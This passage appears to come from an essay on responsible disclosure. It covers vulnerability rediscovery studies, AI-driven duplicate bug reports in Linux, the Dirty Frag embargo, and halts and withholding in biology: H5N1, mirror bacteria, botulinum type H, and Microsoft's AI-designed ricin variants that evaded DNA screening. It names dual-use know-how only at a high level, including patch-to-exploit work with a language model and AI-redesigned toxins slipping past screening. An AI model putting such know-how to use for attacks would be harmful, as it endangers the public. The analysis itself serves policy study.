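Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how good the bet usually is, and they reached different answers. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined 207 exploits, pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw. A private group that RAND calls BUSBY had collected them between 2002 and 2016. Some of the group's researchers had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products. Three analysts searched public databases, mailing lists and other sources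 for signs that an outsider had disclosed each flaw, each spending 30 to 45 minutes on every flaw.

Ablon and Bogart then asked what share of such a stockpile becomes public in a given period, if the owner discards the flaws that have become public at the end of each period. The median was 5.76% for one-year periods and 0.87% for 90-day periods. The yearly share varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points.

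The constant-rate model of rediscovery turns the yearly figure into an average lifetime. A flaw's chance of surviving a year is exp(−r), so

exp(−r) = 1 − 0.0576,

which gives a rate r of 0.059 a year and an average life, 1/r, of about 17 years. But Ablon and Bogart's own estimate of the average life is only 6.9 years. They also assume a constant rate, and theirs implies that about 13.5% of the flaws become public each year.

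The two calculations probably differ because they treat the data differently. The estimate of 6.9 years uses only 127 exploits, which were either still secret or disclosed by an outsider. It leaves out 21 flaws that programmers removed unknowingly while rewriting code for other reasons, and 13 in products that nobody updates any more. No outsider is known to have found these, so omitting them makes flaws seem to stay secret for less time. The yearly figure probably makes them seem to stay secret for longer, because a median gives little weight to a few years in which outsiders disclosed unusually many. For this stockpile, an average of between 7 and 17 years of secrecy seems reasonable. Neither figure includes discoveries that people kept to themselves.

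Individual flaws also varied widely around the average. A quarter of the 127 became public within about 18 months, while another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. Seven of the nine exploits that BUSBY had bought from outsiders became public, after an average of 521 days. This would be expected if more people knew about them from the start, but seven cases are too few to prove it.

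*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used public bug data instead. According to Naked Security, a blog run by the security firm Sophos, the study covered more than 4,300 flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL. The first version put the rate of rediscovery at 15% to 20% within a year. The revised version put it at 12.7% overall, still higher than the 1% to 9% earlier studies reported.

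| Flaws | Share that others found | Period |
|---|---|---|
| BUSBY's stockpile | 0.87% | 90 days (median) |
| BUSBY's stockpile | 5.76% | 1 year (median) |
| BUSBY's stockpile | 40% | all 14 years |
| Chrome | 10.8% | 2009 to 2017 |
| Android | 21.9% | 2016 to 2017 |
| All four public products | 12.7% | whole dataset |

The gap is wider than these percentages show, because rediscovery in the public data happened quickly. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure. If that holds for Chrome alone, other people rediscovered at least 6.5% of its flaws within a month. At 5.76% a year, BUSBY's stockpile would take more than a year to lose that share to rediscovery.

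Ablon and Bogart suggest that people who collect flaws for private use and people who report them look for different flaws in different ways. A researcher reading code by hand tends to find different flaws from an automated tool that bombards a program with unusual inputs. Bug hunters competing for Google's rewards search the same code and send their results to the same place, so they often find the same flaws, and Google can see when they do. The public data also contain many easy flaws because those are the ones people report.

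The public data are the better guide for a researcher deciding whether to accept an embargo, because such researchers have usually found the flaw in popular software by ordinary methods. BUSBY's record is more relevant to an intelligence agency deciding whether to keep a flaw for its own use. Coordinated disclosure relies on the expectation that nobody else will find the flaw before it is fixed. Even at the higher rediscovery rates, that was a reasonable expectation in 2017, since nearly nine in ten of the flaws in Herr and colleagues' data had only one known finder.

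### Many finders with the same tools

By early 2026 AI tools had made collisions much more common, at least in some projects. Willy Tarreau, who helps maintain the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, described the change in a comment quoted by Willison (2026). Two years earlier, the kernel's security team received two or three reports a week. That rose to about ten a week, but the additional reports were all worthless AI output. Since the start of 2026 the team had received five to ten a day, most of them correct. It was also getting duplicate reports every day, which Tarreau said had never happened before.

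Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in a post in May that the private security list had become almost unmanageable. People using the same AI tools kept finding the same flaws, and they couldn't see what others had already reported. Maintainers spent their time forwarding messages or explaining that someone had fixed the problem a week or a month before. He called flaws found with AI "pretty much by definition not secret", as quoted in GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great but they're making the security list almost entirely unmanageable* (2026).

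The Linux kernel's rule that researchers must treat such flaws as public extends an exception in an earlier version of its reporting rules, which let people report a flaw openly if anyone could find it with a widely available scanning tool. Under the new rule, reporters may not publish a working demonstration of the flaw. They should only mention that they have one, so that maintainers can ask for it privately. For flaws that are not yet public, the rules let maintainers hold back a finished fix for up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases.

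Developers of other software had been debating the same question since April on the oss-security mailing list. Jeremy Stanley of the Open Infrastructure Foundation was tempted to give up embargoes for any flaw found with a large language model (LLM). He worried partly that AI companies train their models on users' prompts, so a model might reveal one user's secret to another. The developer Greg Dahlman replied that training a new model takes far longer than an embargo of at most 14 days. Bachmeyer (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, thought parallel discovery was the greater risk, since a model that finds a flaw for an honest researcher can also find it for a criminal. Lang (2026), an engineer at Red Hat, added that his team was getting duplicate reports from independent groups before embargoes ended.

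Douglas Bagnall, a developer of Samba, which lets different operating systems share files, estimated that "maybe a third" of the valid security flaws reported to the project are reported more than once (Bagnall, 2026). He gave no time window, so nobody can turn this into a yearly rate or compare it directly with RAND's. The estimate is one developer's impression, and it misses finders who never report. If it is right, about two-thirds of Samba's valid reported flaws had only one known finder. Torvalds's rule may therefore suit the kernel, which draws enormous attention, better than it suits smaller projects.

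Anand gives a more extreme example. In April he told an online shop about a flaw that let customers get goods for free, and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. He asks how many others had found it and stayed quiet, which can't be worked out from the number of duplicate reports. He chose the case to make a point, so it is weak evidence about the typical flaw.

Collisions are an old problem. Jericho lists six parties who independently found the same Windows flaw in 2009, and suspects there were more. AI tools let more people search for flaws and help each of them find flaws faster, but they also make the searchers less independent.

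### How the Dirty Frag embargo ended

Some commentators took a broken embargo in May 2026 as proof that AI had made secrecy impossible. The embargo covered Dirty Frag, a pair of flaws in the Linux kernel that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. According to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026), the researcher Hyunwoo Kim reported the flaws privately on 29 and 30 April and sent fixes to the kernel networking developers' mailing list. On 7 May he gave the details to a private list for the companies and volunteers who distribute Linux, under an embargo until 12 May. But an outsider published an attack on one of the flaws on 7 May, and Kim then released everything with the distributors' agreement.

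Several accounts describe this as independent discovery. The Decoder reports that third parties had found the same class of flaw independently, and iTnews' headline, *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, suggests the same. The confusion may have begun with Kim's statement, quoted in The Record's *Dirty Frag Linux kernel hit by second major bug*, that an unrelated third party had "independently published the exploit". That doesn't necessarily mean the third party discovered the flaw independently.

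SiCk (2026) gave a different explanation on the mailing list on the evening of 7 May, writing in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* that the attack came from the public fix. A maintainer had added the fix to the kernel's open code. Brad Spengler, a Linux security developer, then pointed out publicly that the change resembled the repair of Copy Fail, a serious flaw disclosed about a week earlier. SiCk read the change, worked out what it repaired, and wrote and published the attack. SiCk had no contact with anyone in the embargo and did not know it existed.

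SiCk speaks for only one publication, "at least one" of those in circulation, so someone else may have found the flaw another way. But that publication's date and its target, one of the two flaws, fit Help Net Security's account of what ended the embargo. James (2026), a Gentoo Linux developer, thanked SiCk on the list for correcting the record. Jericho, who went through the thread, also concluded that the fix had revealed the flaw.

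The embargo therefore ended because the fix was visible in the public code. Kernel developers often repair a flaw publicly without saying that the change matters for security, and hope that nobody notices it among thousands of others. Spengler's comment drew attention to the change, which is an example of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. Jericho describes a similar failure with Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in computer processors, in which one company quietly put its fixes in a public repository and expected no one to recognise them.

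SiCk told iTnews that no AI was involved, so the case is poor evidence that AI tools speed up rediscovery. Another researcher, Kuan-Ting Chen, independently reported one of the same flaws about nine hours after Kim, but this did not end the embargo. SiCk credited both researchers. The distributors had no patches ready when the attack appeared, and The Decoder reports that Microsoft confirmed real attacks within 24 hours.

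### Releasing fixes together

Bagnall also argued for keeping part of the old system. AI tools make it easier to work out an attack from a fix, so it matters more than before that everyone releases the fix at the same time, at least as a defense against opportunists with little skill. For example, after the makers of React, a popular tool for building websites, released several security patches, Anand used a language model to turn the changes into a working attack. This took him 30 minutes, while experienced specialists used to need days.

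An embargo hides a flaw, but it also lets distributors prepare their updates so that users can install them as soon as the fix becomes public. AI tools make hiding less reliable and preparation more valuable, which favours short embargoes over none. If someone else finds a flaw after 30 days on average, then under the constant-rate model the secret has a 79% chance of lasting 7 days, a 63% chance of lasting 14 and a 5% chance of lasting 90. For a flaw like the one in Anand's online shop, which ten other people reported in six weeks, the chance of the secret lasting even a week is below 20%.

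Shorter embargoes do not make repairs faster. Dahlman pointed out that AI had reduced the work of finding and reporting flaws much more than the work of fixing them, and that changing the length of embargoes would not close that gap. Bagnall thought the right policy might depend on how people install the software. Some engineers at his company seem to spend all their time planning upgrades to large cloud systems, while their own desktop programs update without any effort. He wrote that Samba was carrying on more or less as before.

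## Voluntary halts in biology: bird flu and mirror bacteria

A software embargo can end once users have a fix to install. Biologists who find something dangerous can rarely expect a fix soon, and some have tried to stop the research instead of hiding its results. A hidden result can be leaked or found again, but there is nothing to leak if nobody does the experiment. Supporters of a halt can also explain their reasons openly, and usually must to persuade others to join. But a halt gives up any good the research would have done, and any laboratory with the means can break it.

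### The moratorium of 1974

The usual model for such halts is the moratorium on recombinant DNA research that American scientists observed from mid-1974 until the Asilomar conference of February 1975. They worried that a microbe carrying genes from another organism might escape from a laboratory and make people ill. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued rules that sorted experiments by risk and matched them to levels of laboratory containment (Ornes 2026, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*).

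The historian Luis Campos told Ornes that Asilomar, which people often cite as proof that scientists can govern themselves, was "incredibly messy and human". Nobel laureates argued on both sides, and the participants said little about the people the technology would affect. They began to set guidelines only after lawyers brought up liability. The moratorium also required fairly little of scientists, who had to wait about eight months and could expect to resume their work.

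### Two bird flu papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that is very dangerous to the few people who catch it. Until 2011 nobody knew whether it could evolve to spread among mammals. Two teams with NIH funding then showed that it could. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. Each produced a form of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. The teams took different approaches but found some of the same things, which Fouchier called "a shock to me and to Yoshi", according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012). If one team had kept quiet, the other would still have published much the same result.

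Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. That autumn the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on research that others could misuse, reviewed both manuscripts. In December 2011 it asked the journals to leave out the details that would let someone reproduce the viruses. The board still wanted the main finding published, because it showed that H5N1 could cause a pandemic. Google made a similar choice in 2026 when it published the resource requirements of its quantum circuits but not the circuits.

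The board worried about both bioterrorism and accidents. Butler explains in *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* that if the details came out, more laboratories might work on the viruses, and one might let a virus escape. The board's advice was not binding, but the NIH accepted it and the journals held the papers back.

In January 2012 about 40 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, began a voluntary pause in experiments of this kind, planned for 60 days. The pause applied to new work, not to the two finished papers.

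The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 experts, most of them flu researchers, to Geneva in February. They extended the pause and concluded that the journals should publish both papers in full after a few months, during which scientists would explain the benefits to the public. The US government and the board's chairman, Paul Keim, still disagreed. David Fidler, an expert in international law, thought the participants had accepted the delay because they hoped the Americans would change their minds.

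The board changed its mind after meeting again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. It recommended unanimously that Kawaoka's be published in full, and voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. *Nature* printed Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* printed Fouchier's in June.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) set out both sides of the second vote. The majority thought the revised paper would not help anyone make a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between mammals. The minority thought it would, and that Fouchier's virus appeared to be as harmful as the natural one. The majority also expected the results to help health officials watch for dangerous strains in birds and other animals. The minority replied that the virus might evolve differently in nature, and that existing surveillance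 could not detect a highly transmissible strain before it had spread. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because the board also relied on unpublished data and a classified briefing.

### Why redaction failed

*Science* and *Nature* had agreed in principle to cut the details, but only if the US government found a way to send the full papers to researchers and health officials who needed them. The government had no system for doing this. The experts in Geneva decided that building one was impractical, and the board noted that it raised many complex legal questions. Both the majority and the minority called for one anyway. This would be a form of managed access, in which only people who have passed a check receive sensitive details.

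Gregory Breit's committee had done something similar in 1940, sending sensitive nuclear papers to a small number of researchers, mostly Americans whom Breit already trusted. In 2012 the people with the best claim to the details included health officials in every country where H5N1 was circulating. The board feared that these officials might stop cooperating on flu if the United States seemed to be keeping useful information from them. Szilard's 1939 plan for laboratories in four countries to exchange manuscripts privately might have run into the same problem, but it collapsed before anyone could try it.

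The board also got involved too late. When it first saw the manuscripts, both teams had finished their experiments and were preparing to publish. By February many flu researchers had read the papers, and the molecular biologist Richard Ebright, a critic of the research, told Butler that there was little to gain by restricting them. The board wrote that scientists should identify such risks early in a project, not when a manuscript is ready. Based on the H5N1 and mousepox cases, Lewis and colleagues also recommend trying to anticipate a hazard before anyone does the work.

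Kawaoka's paper appeared about five months after the board's request, and Fouchier's about six months after. The request probably delayed them by less than that, since the journals would have needed some of that time anyway. The US government used the delay to write a policy, introduced on 29 March, that required federal agencies to review the risks of research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins.

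### What the pause changed

The pause was planned for 60 days but lasted a year. On 23 January 2013, 40 scientists declared it over in a letter to *Science* and *Nature*, according to CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013). They said work should resume in countries that had dealt with the safety questions. The United States was not yet one of them, because officials were still finishing funding guidelines for the research. Fouchier said the group had not waited for the Americans because nobody knew how long they would take. He planned to restart, within weeks, the part of his work that the NIH did not fund, while the funder's decision kept Kawaoka's work on hold.

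A *Nature* editorial said the pause had led to closer scrutiny of the claimed health benefits and to better explanations of the safety precautions. It also praised new WHO guidelines, which advised laboratories that could not control the risks to stay out of the field. But after a year there was still no independent analysis of whether the benefits outweighed the risks. Ebright called the end of the pause "premature and irresponsible". He complained that scientists and funders with a stake in the work had dominated the meetings, and that the WHO and the NIH had promised a broader discussion like Asilomar but never held it.

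Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, wanted the experiments to continue and trusted both teams, but he objected that a year of talks had not settled how to share the results safely. He was concerned about terrorists, but also about vaccine companies and universities with poorer safety standards.

The pause delayed follow-up experiments by about a year, and several governments used the time to review their rules. It is weak evidence of whether scientists would give up a line of research for good, because the signatories thought their work was valuable and always meant to return to it.

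### Giving up mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria are hypothetical microbes made entirely of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, as gloves do, but living things almost always use only one form of each. Immune systems and the natural enemies of bacteria rely heavily on these shapes to recognise their targets, so they might fail to stop a mirror bacterium. It could then infect people, animals and plants and spread through the environment.

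Nobody has built a mirror bacterium. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (November 2026), Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues wrote that scientists might be able to build one in 10 to 30 years. Researchers could therefore stop well before they had anything dangerous to hide.

In 1992 chemists warned in *Science* that mirror-image organisms would be immune to attack by normal life, and advised anyone hoping to make them to think carefully first (Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*). At the time the idea seemed too remote to worry about. In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to propose daring projects for the US National Science Foundation, and they chose mirror bacteria. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who attended, told Ornes that everybody thought the idea was "cool". He also recalled that the group included no immunologist or specialist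 in infectious disease.

The foundation awarded two grants that year, worth nearly $4 million in total, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Their stated aim was to design, build and safely deploy mirror cells. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, was one of the recipients.

The doubts came from outside this group. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had been studying the risks with money from the foundation Open Philanthropy. In February 2022 he described them over dinner to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, and hoped to hear that he was wrong. Relman consulted ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, and none could reassure him. A larger group, which included Adamala, then spent late 2023 and early 2024 trying to disprove the claim that mirror cells would be catastrophic. Glass heard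 the arguments early in 2024 and realised that his work of the past 20 years might be helping to make such a disaster possible.

In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, Adamala and Glass explain why they changed their minds about mirror cells. They had hoped that the cells would be easier to study without contamination and could produce drugs that the body breaks down slowly. They came to think that an escape could be disastrous and impossible to stop. They also doubted that mirror life offered any benefit scientists could not get another way, because chemists already make small mirror molecules safely.

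That made their decision easier than the flu researchers' decision. Kawaoka believed his experiments would help the world prepare for a pandemic that might come anyway. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which already existed when experts raised the alarm and which gave the countries that had them a strategic advantage. Mirror bacteria do not exist and seem to have few uses.

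According to the J. Craig Venter Institute, 38 scientists in nine countries published a warning in *Science* in December 2024. They included two Nobel laureates and several people who had tried to create mirror life, among them Adamala and the biochemist Michael Kay, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. They argued that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that the danger was much smaller than it looked. By contrast, the scientists who paused their work in 1974 and 2012 had expected to resume once there were suitable rules.

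### Whether the warning spreads the idea

The group could not ask the world to avoid making mirror bacteria without explaining why, and the warning might give someone the idea. For nearly three years after Esvelt's dinner with Relman, the scientists kept their discussions mostly private. Before publishing, they briefed the White House, the United Nations, the British and Singaporean governments and several funders.

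In *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria*, the 299-page study that accompanied the warning, Adamala and colleagues (2024) concede that publication draws attention to a potentially destructive technology and that publicity is not always the best way to deal with a threat. One of their two reasons for choosing it here is that well-meaning scientists would probably create mirror bacteria in time if nobody objected. Several funders had already paid for work in that direction, and an accident could do irreversible harm.

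Their second reason is that people who do intend harm could make little use of the warning soon. Creating mirror bacteria within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, with many skilled scientists, a large budget and free access to specialised supplies. A reckless or malicious group could hardly manage this alone, and the warning makes it less likely that honest scientists and funders will unknowingly do the difficult parts for it. They wanted this discussion to start while the technical barriers were still high.

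The first argument is hard to rebut. A private appeal could have reached Adamala and the other grant holders, but not a student who entered the field five years later. The idea was also already public through the 1992 letter and a 2010 *Wired* article that described the possible catastrophe. The respected scientists who published the warning, with a long report to support it, mostly drew more attention to the idea.

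The second argument depends on how high the barriers are. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* reports that the Harvard geneticist George Church has said a "sufficiently mischievous" person could already start from published work. If he is right, the warning is riskier than its authors thought. But the useful information would then be in the earlier papers, and keeping quiet about the danger would not remove it from them. Few people are yet in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", because almost nobody can apply the idea.

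There is no public sign that the warning has backfired. Ireland reports that the people who wrote it do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria. This is weak evidence, because a hostile programme would be secret, and one that began in 2025 would have few results yet.

### Calls for a moratorium

Supporters of a halt have found it easier to win agreement in principle than a formal ban. In 2025, participants at the Spirit of Asilomar conference signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research showed convincingly that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and several other American funders said they would not fund work aimed at creating mirror organisms. The funders' refusals may matter more than the statements, since funding constraints kept Kawaoka's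 work on hold in 2013.

In February 2026 Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not yet imposed a moratorium. He thought nobody could object to a rule against research that leads directly to mirror life, and he wanted to begin there. The next month the United Nations' scientific advisory board warned that further progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, putting it within reach of more people. In July Fady was still calling for a global moratorium, in BBC Science Focus's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*. That month Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) found in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had yet to set out any policy on the subject.

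### Zhu's objection

The best-known opponent of a broad halt is Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules. In a comment in *Nature*, Zhu (2025) accepts that a ban on creating dangerous organisms should be uncontroversial, but he objects to stopping the basic research that might one day contribute to them.

One of his reasons is that the danger is distant. His group needed nearly four years to make a single long piece of a mirror-image protein, and even a simple bacterium has hundreds to thousands of different components. Scientists do not yet know how to assemble an ordinary living cell from its parts, let alone a mirror one. He argues that if such remote possibilities justified a moratorium, so would many others in chemistry, physics and computer science. He compares a moratorium to banning alternating current long before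 cities had electricity.

Zhu also points to the medical benefits that would be lost. Researchers are developing dozens of mirror-image molecules as drugs for cancer, infections and other diseases, because these molecules last longer in the body and provoke a milder immune response. Adamala and Glass also want research on small mirror molecules to continue, so the dispute is about more advanced work. Adamala would stop before anyone makes a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. Zhu wants one because it could speed up the search for drugs. Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025), in *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, think a more careful debate about the technologies that come before mirror life should replace the argument over a ban.

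Zhu proposes a checkpoint instead of a halt. When someone first builds an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts, he says, governments should review the risks and write rules. He expects them to have enough time because a mirror cell would be much harder to make.

Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, doubt that this kind of step-by-step regulation would give much protection. They see few reliable warning signs, and think containment may become impossible with the first successful experiment. Whether a treaty negotiated after the first cell would arrive in time depends on how long the second cell takes. If the gap averaged ten years, with the same chance of success each year, and the treaty took five years to negotiate, it would come too late about 39% of the time (1 − e^−0.5). This probably overstates the risk, since success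 is unlikely in the first few years of such a hard project. Still, Zhu's plan would be safer if governments prepared the rules before the checkpoint, and Kalra and colleagues recommend starting early on laws and treaties.

Other critics doubt that mirror bacteria would be so dangerous. Andrew Ellington, who develops synthetic organisms at the University of Texas at Austin, expects them to compete badly with natural bacteria and questions the value of raising the alarm so early, according to Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, says that some mirror-image molecules have provoked strong immune responses in animals and that several common antibiotics should still work. Early computer simulations by Fady's centre suggest that few antibiotics would work, but Ireland describes the evidence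 on the immune system as less certain. The centre now offers grants for experiments on both questions that do not bring anyone closer to making a mirror cell. If the results reassured immunologists, the 2024 authors would have to reconsider, since they asked for this kind of evidence.

Kalra and colleagues reject secrecy as a way of preventing mirror life, because the materials and skills exist in many countries and hidden research would make rivals suspicious of one another. They want the United States to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects others of doing so, and to seek an understanding with China first. In 1939 Joliot also wanted a pact that covered every laboratory able to do the work, but that would have had to include German ones. Agreement looks more likely now, at least on the organisms themselves. Zhu and more than a dozen other researchers are already drawing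 up voluntary limits, with a commitment to prevent the creation of anything, mirror-image or not, that could endanger human health or the environment.

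## Publishing a toxin finding without its data

A halt works only before anyone has a result. Biologists who already have a result can publish the finding and withhold the data behind it, but the bird flu dispute showed that they then need a way to share the data with people who have a good reason to see it. In 2013 a team in California withheld a toxin's gene sequence without solving this problem. A team led by Microsoft faced the same problem in 2023 and set up a system for sharing its data before publishing in full.

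### A toxin that no antitoxin seemed to stop

Botulinum toxin, which certain bacteria produce, is the most poisonous substance known. It causes paralysis by blocking the chemicals nerves use to send signals. Until 2013 scientists knew of seven types, A to G, the last discovered in 1970. They had an antitoxin for each and generally told the types apart by which antitoxin worked.

Stephen Arnon's laboratory at the California Department of Public Health found that bacteria from a baby with botulism made two toxins. One was type B. None of the seven antitoxins neutralised the other in tests on mice, according to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, so the team named it type H. The researchers made their own antitoxin in rabbits, but it was fairly weak.

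The team described the toxin in two papers in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* in October 2013. The journal normally requires authors to put gene sequences in a public database, but its editors agreed to leave this one out until someone had developed an antitoxin.

Before publishing, Arnon consulted officials from the NIH, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the Defense Department and the FBI in May 2012. His department later gave reporters the impression that these agencies had wanted the sequence withheld. It corrected this in April 2014, after NPR (2014) asked about the case. The agencies had supported publication and had not recommended leaving anything out. One of the journal's editors said that withholding the sequence was Arnon's idea.

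### Requests for the strain

The officials did want the bacteria, so that they could test whether the antitoxins in the national stockpile would work. Leonard Smith, of the US Army's infectious disease institute, recalled that everyone from the government asked for the strain at the 2012 meeting, and that Arnon was very reluctant to release it. That September Michael Kurilla, who ran biodefence research at the NIH, wrote to Arnon that if the talks stayed unproductive he would "simply declare defeat" on what might be a serious vulnerability. The CDC first asked for the strain in 2011 and received it in January 2014, three months after the papers came out.

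Other botulinum experts also failed to get the sequence. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School asked for it by email and at a conference. He told NPR that Arnon advised him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin. Rummel took this to mean that Iranian scientists might use the sequence to make a weapon. Eric Johnson of the University of Wisconsin, who had studied the toxin for 30 years, could not get the strain or the sequence. He wrote to the journal that nobody could judge whether the toxin was new until other laboratories had access to it.

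### A mistaken alarm

The CDC found in less than a year that the alarm was mistaken. NPR reported that by December 2014 the agency's tests in mice had shown that the stockpiled antitoxin worked. The toxin was a natural hybrid. The part that attacks nerve cells resembled type F, but the larger part that antibodies recognise resembled type A, so the type A antitoxin neutralised it. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration, who knew of the CDC's early results, published the gene sequence that same month.

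Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC's botulism laboratory team, suggested to CIDRAP that the California researchers had used an older, less potent antitoxin, though she called this a guess.

Arnon's team had promised to release the sequence once an antitoxin existed. One already did, but nobody could learn this without the strain. If the CDC had received the strain at the end of 2011 and worked as fast as it did in 2014, it would have known by the end of 2012, assuming it could already test the newer antitoxin. The papers that appeared ten months later could then have described an unusual hybrid that doctors knew how to treat. Instead, officials were unsure for years whether the stockpile would work, and work began on a new antitoxin that nobody needed.

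Sharing the sequence in confidence might also have exposed the mistake. Rummel already suspected a hybrid, and the sequence would have given him good reason to press for a test with the type A antitoxin. The sequence's resemblance to type A would not have settled the question by itself, since Arnon's team had the sequence and still believed the toxin was new.

### The case for caution in 2013

Withholding the sequence was reasonable given what Arnon knew in 2013. Scientific American's *Researchers Keep Mum on Botulism Discovery* reported that several governments were known or suspected to have studied botulinum toxin as a weapon, and that a Japanese cult had tried to use it in Tokyo. Independent rediscovery also seemed unlikely, because the strain came from a single patient and nobody had reported a new type for more than 40 years. David Relman, the Stanford microbiologist who later helped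 investigate the dangers of mirror bacteria, thought the team had done the right thing. But he warned that withholding would bring only temporary benefits, and that it would damage research if scientists did it casually or often.

One of the journal's reviewers recommended the main alternative, which was to wait and publish everything together. The reviewer agreed that the sequence was too risky to release immediately, but thought the papers had little value for medicine or defence without it. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the bird flu studies, also asked why the team was in a hurry. Gilberto Chavez, a deputy director at the California department, answered that even partial publication would help doctors diagnose and treat botulism. Fouchier replied that other laboratories could not use the papers to recognise the strain. Rummel made the same point, and they were probably right. The papers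 made the existence of an untreatable toxin public but gave other laboratories little help in detecting it.

None of the arguments for caution justified keeping the strain from the CDC. American rules already let approved laboratories exchange dangerous microbes, and Arnon's department eventually shared the strain under those rules. If the toxin was dangerous enough to justify hiding its gene, testing the antitoxins against it was urgent. The department later said it had proceeded carefully because "there was no immediate threat".

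Paul Keim, who had chaired the advisory board during the bird flu dispute, reached a similar conclusion in 2015. He praised the team for leaving the sequence out of the papers, but thought it could have sent the strain to other laboratories sooner, perhaps before publication. He also argued the team could have shared the sequence under confidentiality agreements. To keep researchers from using secrecy against their competitors, he suggested that "a non-conflicted third party" could hold such data, or that the restrictions could expire on a set date.

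### Microsoft tells the DNA companies first

Scientists who need a gene usually order it from a company that makes DNA. Many of these companies use software to check orders for the genes of toxins and dangerous viruses. In October 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They found that AI tools for designing proteins could produce altered versions of the toxin ricin that the software almost always missed. An American biosecurity official at the workshop told Horvitz he probably should not distribute the paper, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon*.

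Horvitz and Wittmann kept the paper confidential but took the problem straight to DNA companies and the makers of screening software. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, the group reasoned that anyone who could repeat the experiment within a few hours already knew enough to be told. Jacob Beal, who worked on one of the screening programs, saw no reason to offer "an open door to people on the outside".

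Wittmann told a Microsoft Research podcast that all the major screening systems had an initial repair within a week or two. But a repair that caught altered ricin might miss other toxins, so the group spent ten months confidentially testing and improving the software on 72 toxins and viral proteins. Around July 2024, it disclosed the flaw and the repairs together to an industry consortium, which now has more than 40 members in ten countries. The procedure closely followed the embargoes that software companies use for security flaws.

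The improved software caught 72% of the altered proteins on average and nearly all of the most hazardous ones, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) puts the share of potentially dangerous sequences that still get through at about 3%. These figures depend on computer predictions of which proteins might work. The researchers made none of the proteins in a laboratory, so nobody knows how many would be toxic. Microsoft may therefore also have been partly mistaken in its alarm, but the mistake would have done little harm, because the companies could improve their software without knowing which proteins were toxic.

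The order of events was very different in the two cases.

| | Botulinum toxin | AI-designed toxin variants |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders ask for the material or hear of the problem | 2011 | late 2023 |
| Defenders can start work | January 2014 | late 2023 |
| Defenders have a defence that works | by December 2014 | first repair within about two weeks, wider repairs by about July 2024 |
| Publication | October 2013 | preprint in December 2024, full paper in October 2025 |
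| Other researchers can get the withheld data | December 2014 | October 2025, on application |

Arnon's team told the public about the toxin before the CDC could test a defence against it, whereas Microsoft's team waited until the companies had improved their software. Microsoft had an easier task, since it had no dangerous microbe to ship and could quickly identify the companies that needed to know. But its secret was harder to keep, because the study used freely available tools and someone else might have repeated it at any time. Arnon's strain came from one patient, so he could have given it to the CDC with little risk that anyone else would obtain it.

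### The journal's objection

The Microsoft group wrote its first paper within a month, but then spent at least a year and a half deciding what to publish. It asked government agencies and biosecurity experts, who disagreed. Some wanted full disclosure so that people could build defences, while others thought researchers should never share this kind of information. In December 2024 the group posted a preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, which left out much of the detail.

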